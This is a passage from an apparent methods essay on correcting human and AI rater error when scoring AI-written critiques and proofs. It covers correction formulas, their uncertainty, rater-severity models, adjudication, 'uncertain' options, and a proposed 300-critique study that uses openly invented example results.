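Checking only a small sample can miss many errors. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts checked every error that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. They found that the judge had wrongly faulted some proofs for leaving out a case that the problem didn't ask for. They also checked a random 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classed as taking a different route from the human proof. Even if all 18 had been sound, up to about 15% of the 371, or some 57 proofs, could have been flawed without making that result very surprising.

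The experts can also miss errors. They should miss fewer if they work without a time limit, write down exactly where an answer fails, and start without seeing the first rater's verdict. If experts and raters still overlook the same errors, the study will underestimate *a*, and no formula can correct for that.

### How the uncertainty grows

A corrected share is less certain than the raw one, because the correction divides by 1 − a − b and adds the uncertainty about *a* and *b*. If the study measures the three quantities on separate sets of answers, the standard error of x is approximately

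√[SE(q)² + (1 − x)²SE(a)² + x²SE(b)²] / (1 − a − b).

If *q* in the earlier example is measured on 1,000 answers, and *a* and *b* on 100 known answers each, the raw share is 70%, give or take 3 percentage points, and the corrected share is 62%, give or take 8. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected share comes from *a* and *b*, so measuring *q* on more answers, however many, would only reduce the margin to about 7 points. Adding more answers with known errors would help more.

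If the raters accepted 60% of incorrect answers instead of 30%, the denominator would shrink from 0.65 to 0.35, and the margin would grow to about 15 points. When a + b reaches 1, raters accept correct and incorrect answers equally often, so their verdicts can't be used to estimate a corrected score.

Corrected critique scores become imprecise sooner as *a* rises, because the correction divides by 1 − 2a. With 100 critiques and an approval rate near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Correction raises it to 12.5 points if a = 0.30 and 50 points if a = 0.45, even if the researchers know *a* exactly. At that point, giving raters more time or otherwise improving their conditions would be better than correcting their scores.

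### Harsh and lenient raters

So far, *a* and *b* have been averages over all raters. Individual raters differ, and a critic whose work happens to go to a harsh rater gets a lower score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, adjust for this with a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. For one rating, it sets

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k.

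Here P_k is the probability of a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. θ is the output's quality, δ is the difficulty of doing well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. The last term, τ_k, describes how readily this rater moves from one score to the next, so its values differ between a rater who avoids both ends of the scale and one who uses all of it.

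Suppose a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) is equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6. For a rater with ρ = 1 and the same τ_k, the odds of a 6 against a 5 fall from 1 to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so when this rater gives a 5 or a 6, it is a 6 27% of the time.

The method can separate raters' severity from the quality of the critiques only if raters score some of the same items, and those shared items link all the raters, directly or through other raters. If one group rates all the critiques by X and another group rates all those by Y, a low average for X could mean poor critiques or harsh raters.

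Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to a public OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. A simpler model with no terms for raters had already swapped the systems in second and third place, so the rater adjustment explains only part of the change. No reference scores exist to show which ranking is right.

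Severity is measured relative to the other raters. If all 15 miss the same invented fact, the model rates the summary as good and none of the raters stands out as unusual. Severity also differs from skill, since a lenient rater has a high *a* and a low *b*, while a careless one can have a high rate of both. Severity models make scores from different raters comparable, but the study still needs known answers to check whether those scores are right.

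### Settling disagreements

When two raters disagree, a third person can examine the answer and decide. The coordinator of the *Open Proof Corpus* also used disagreements to improve the instructions and talked to judges who disagreed with others unusually often.

Adjudicating disagreements corrects most unrelated mistakes but none that both judges share. Suppose two judges grade every proof, and an adjudicator who is always right settles their disagreements. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, settling the 9.6% of proofs on which they disagree cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.3%. If both judges also miss the same errors in a further 5% of proofs, the error rate falls from 10% to about 5.3%. The judges agree equally often before adjudication in both cases, so the adjudicator has to check a random sample of the proofs on which they agreed to tell the two cases apart.

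The same caution applies to panels of AI judges. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three models from different companies decided whether a review had caught each planted error. They were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, and a second stage reversed only 2.7%. The low reversal rate shows that the procedure is stable, but all three models could still be making the same mistakes.

An adjudicator also needs a rule for gaps that a reader could repair. Abouzaid and colleagues told their referees to ask whether they would trust a specialist to fix the gap without having to check the correction themselves. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions. Referees still have to use judgement under this rule, but they ask the same question about every gap.

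### An "uncertain" option

Some forms let raters say that they are unsure. Schmitt and colleagues offer "Not Sure" for each kind of error. The judges of the *Open Proof Corpus* could mark a verdict as uncertain or decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted. These options keep some guesses out of the data and show the adjudicator which items to check first.

Researchers shouldn't drop the uncertain cases, because they are likely to include many nearly correct answers. Suppose raters judge 100 incorrect answers, reject 60, accept 25 and mark 15 as uncertain. Without the uncertain ones, a = 25/85 = 29%. The rate for all 100 could be between 25% and 40%, depending on how the raters would have judged the other 15. Asking raters for a best guess whenever they mark an answer as uncertain keeps these cases in the estimate.

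The form should also separate doubt from rating indeterminacy, because more time or a better-qualified rater can resolve only the doubt.

### A study of 300 critiques

A medium-sized study can combine these methods and make a comparison missing from the literature by having people rate the same critiques with and without the reference verdict. In this study, three critics each critique the same 100 answers.

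| Part of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Answers with a natural error | 30 |
| Answers with a planted error | 30 |
| Correct answers | 40 |
| Critiques, one by each of three critics per answer | 300 |
| Ratings by five raters who don't know the reference verdict | 300 |
| Ratings by five other raters who do | 300 |

Before anyone rates a critique, two experts independently judge each answer without a time limit and mark where any errors occur. A third expert settles disagreements and rechecks 20 randomly chosen answers on which the first two agreed. The experts also check that each planted error makes its answer incorrect.

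Each rater gets 60 answers with one critique each, 20 from each of the three critics, so a harsh rater affects all three critics equally. Nobody sees two critiques of the same answer, since the first could reveal the error. Any two raters in a group can share 30 answers, which is enough to compare their severity. At ten minutes per rating, each rater needs ten hours.

The uninformed raters first record a verdict on the answer, giving their best guess if unsure. They then read the critique, record a second verdict and say whether they approve the critique. The informed raters see the reference verdict and the marked error from the start, so they can also judge whether the critic's reason is true.

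This example of the analysis uses invented results. The uninformed raters' first verdicts include 180 on incorrect answers and 120 on correct ones. The raters accept the answer in 54 of the 180 and reject it in 6 of the 120, so a = 0.30 and b = 0.05. They accept it in 21 of the 90 verdicts on planted errors (23%) and 33 of the 90 on natural errors (37%). Three raters who judge the same answer tend to make the same mistake. If this makes the 180 verdicts worth only 90 independent ones, the 13-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points and could be chance, rather than a sign that planted errors are easier to spot.

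Next, take the best critic, which flags 54 of the 60 incorrect answers. Its true score is 0.90. The uninformed raters approve 48 of its 60 critiques, or 0.80, and the simple correction gives

(0.80 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 1.25.

This is impossible, and the second verdicts show why. In 16 cases, a rater had accepted an answer that the critic then flagged, and in 8 of those the rater changed their mind. With c = 0.5, the correction becomes

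(0.80 − 0.30) / (0.40 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.91,

close to the true 0.90. The margin of error is still about 23 points either way, so the ratings alone could separate this critic from one that flags half of the errors, but probably not from one that flags three-quarters.

Knowing the verdict should affect ratings most clearly for critiques that call an incorrect answer correct. If the other two critics flag 30 and 18 of the 60 incorrect answers, the three critics together write 78 such critiques. Informed raters should approve almost none of them. Uninformed raters who keep their first verdicts would approve about 23, or 30%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.
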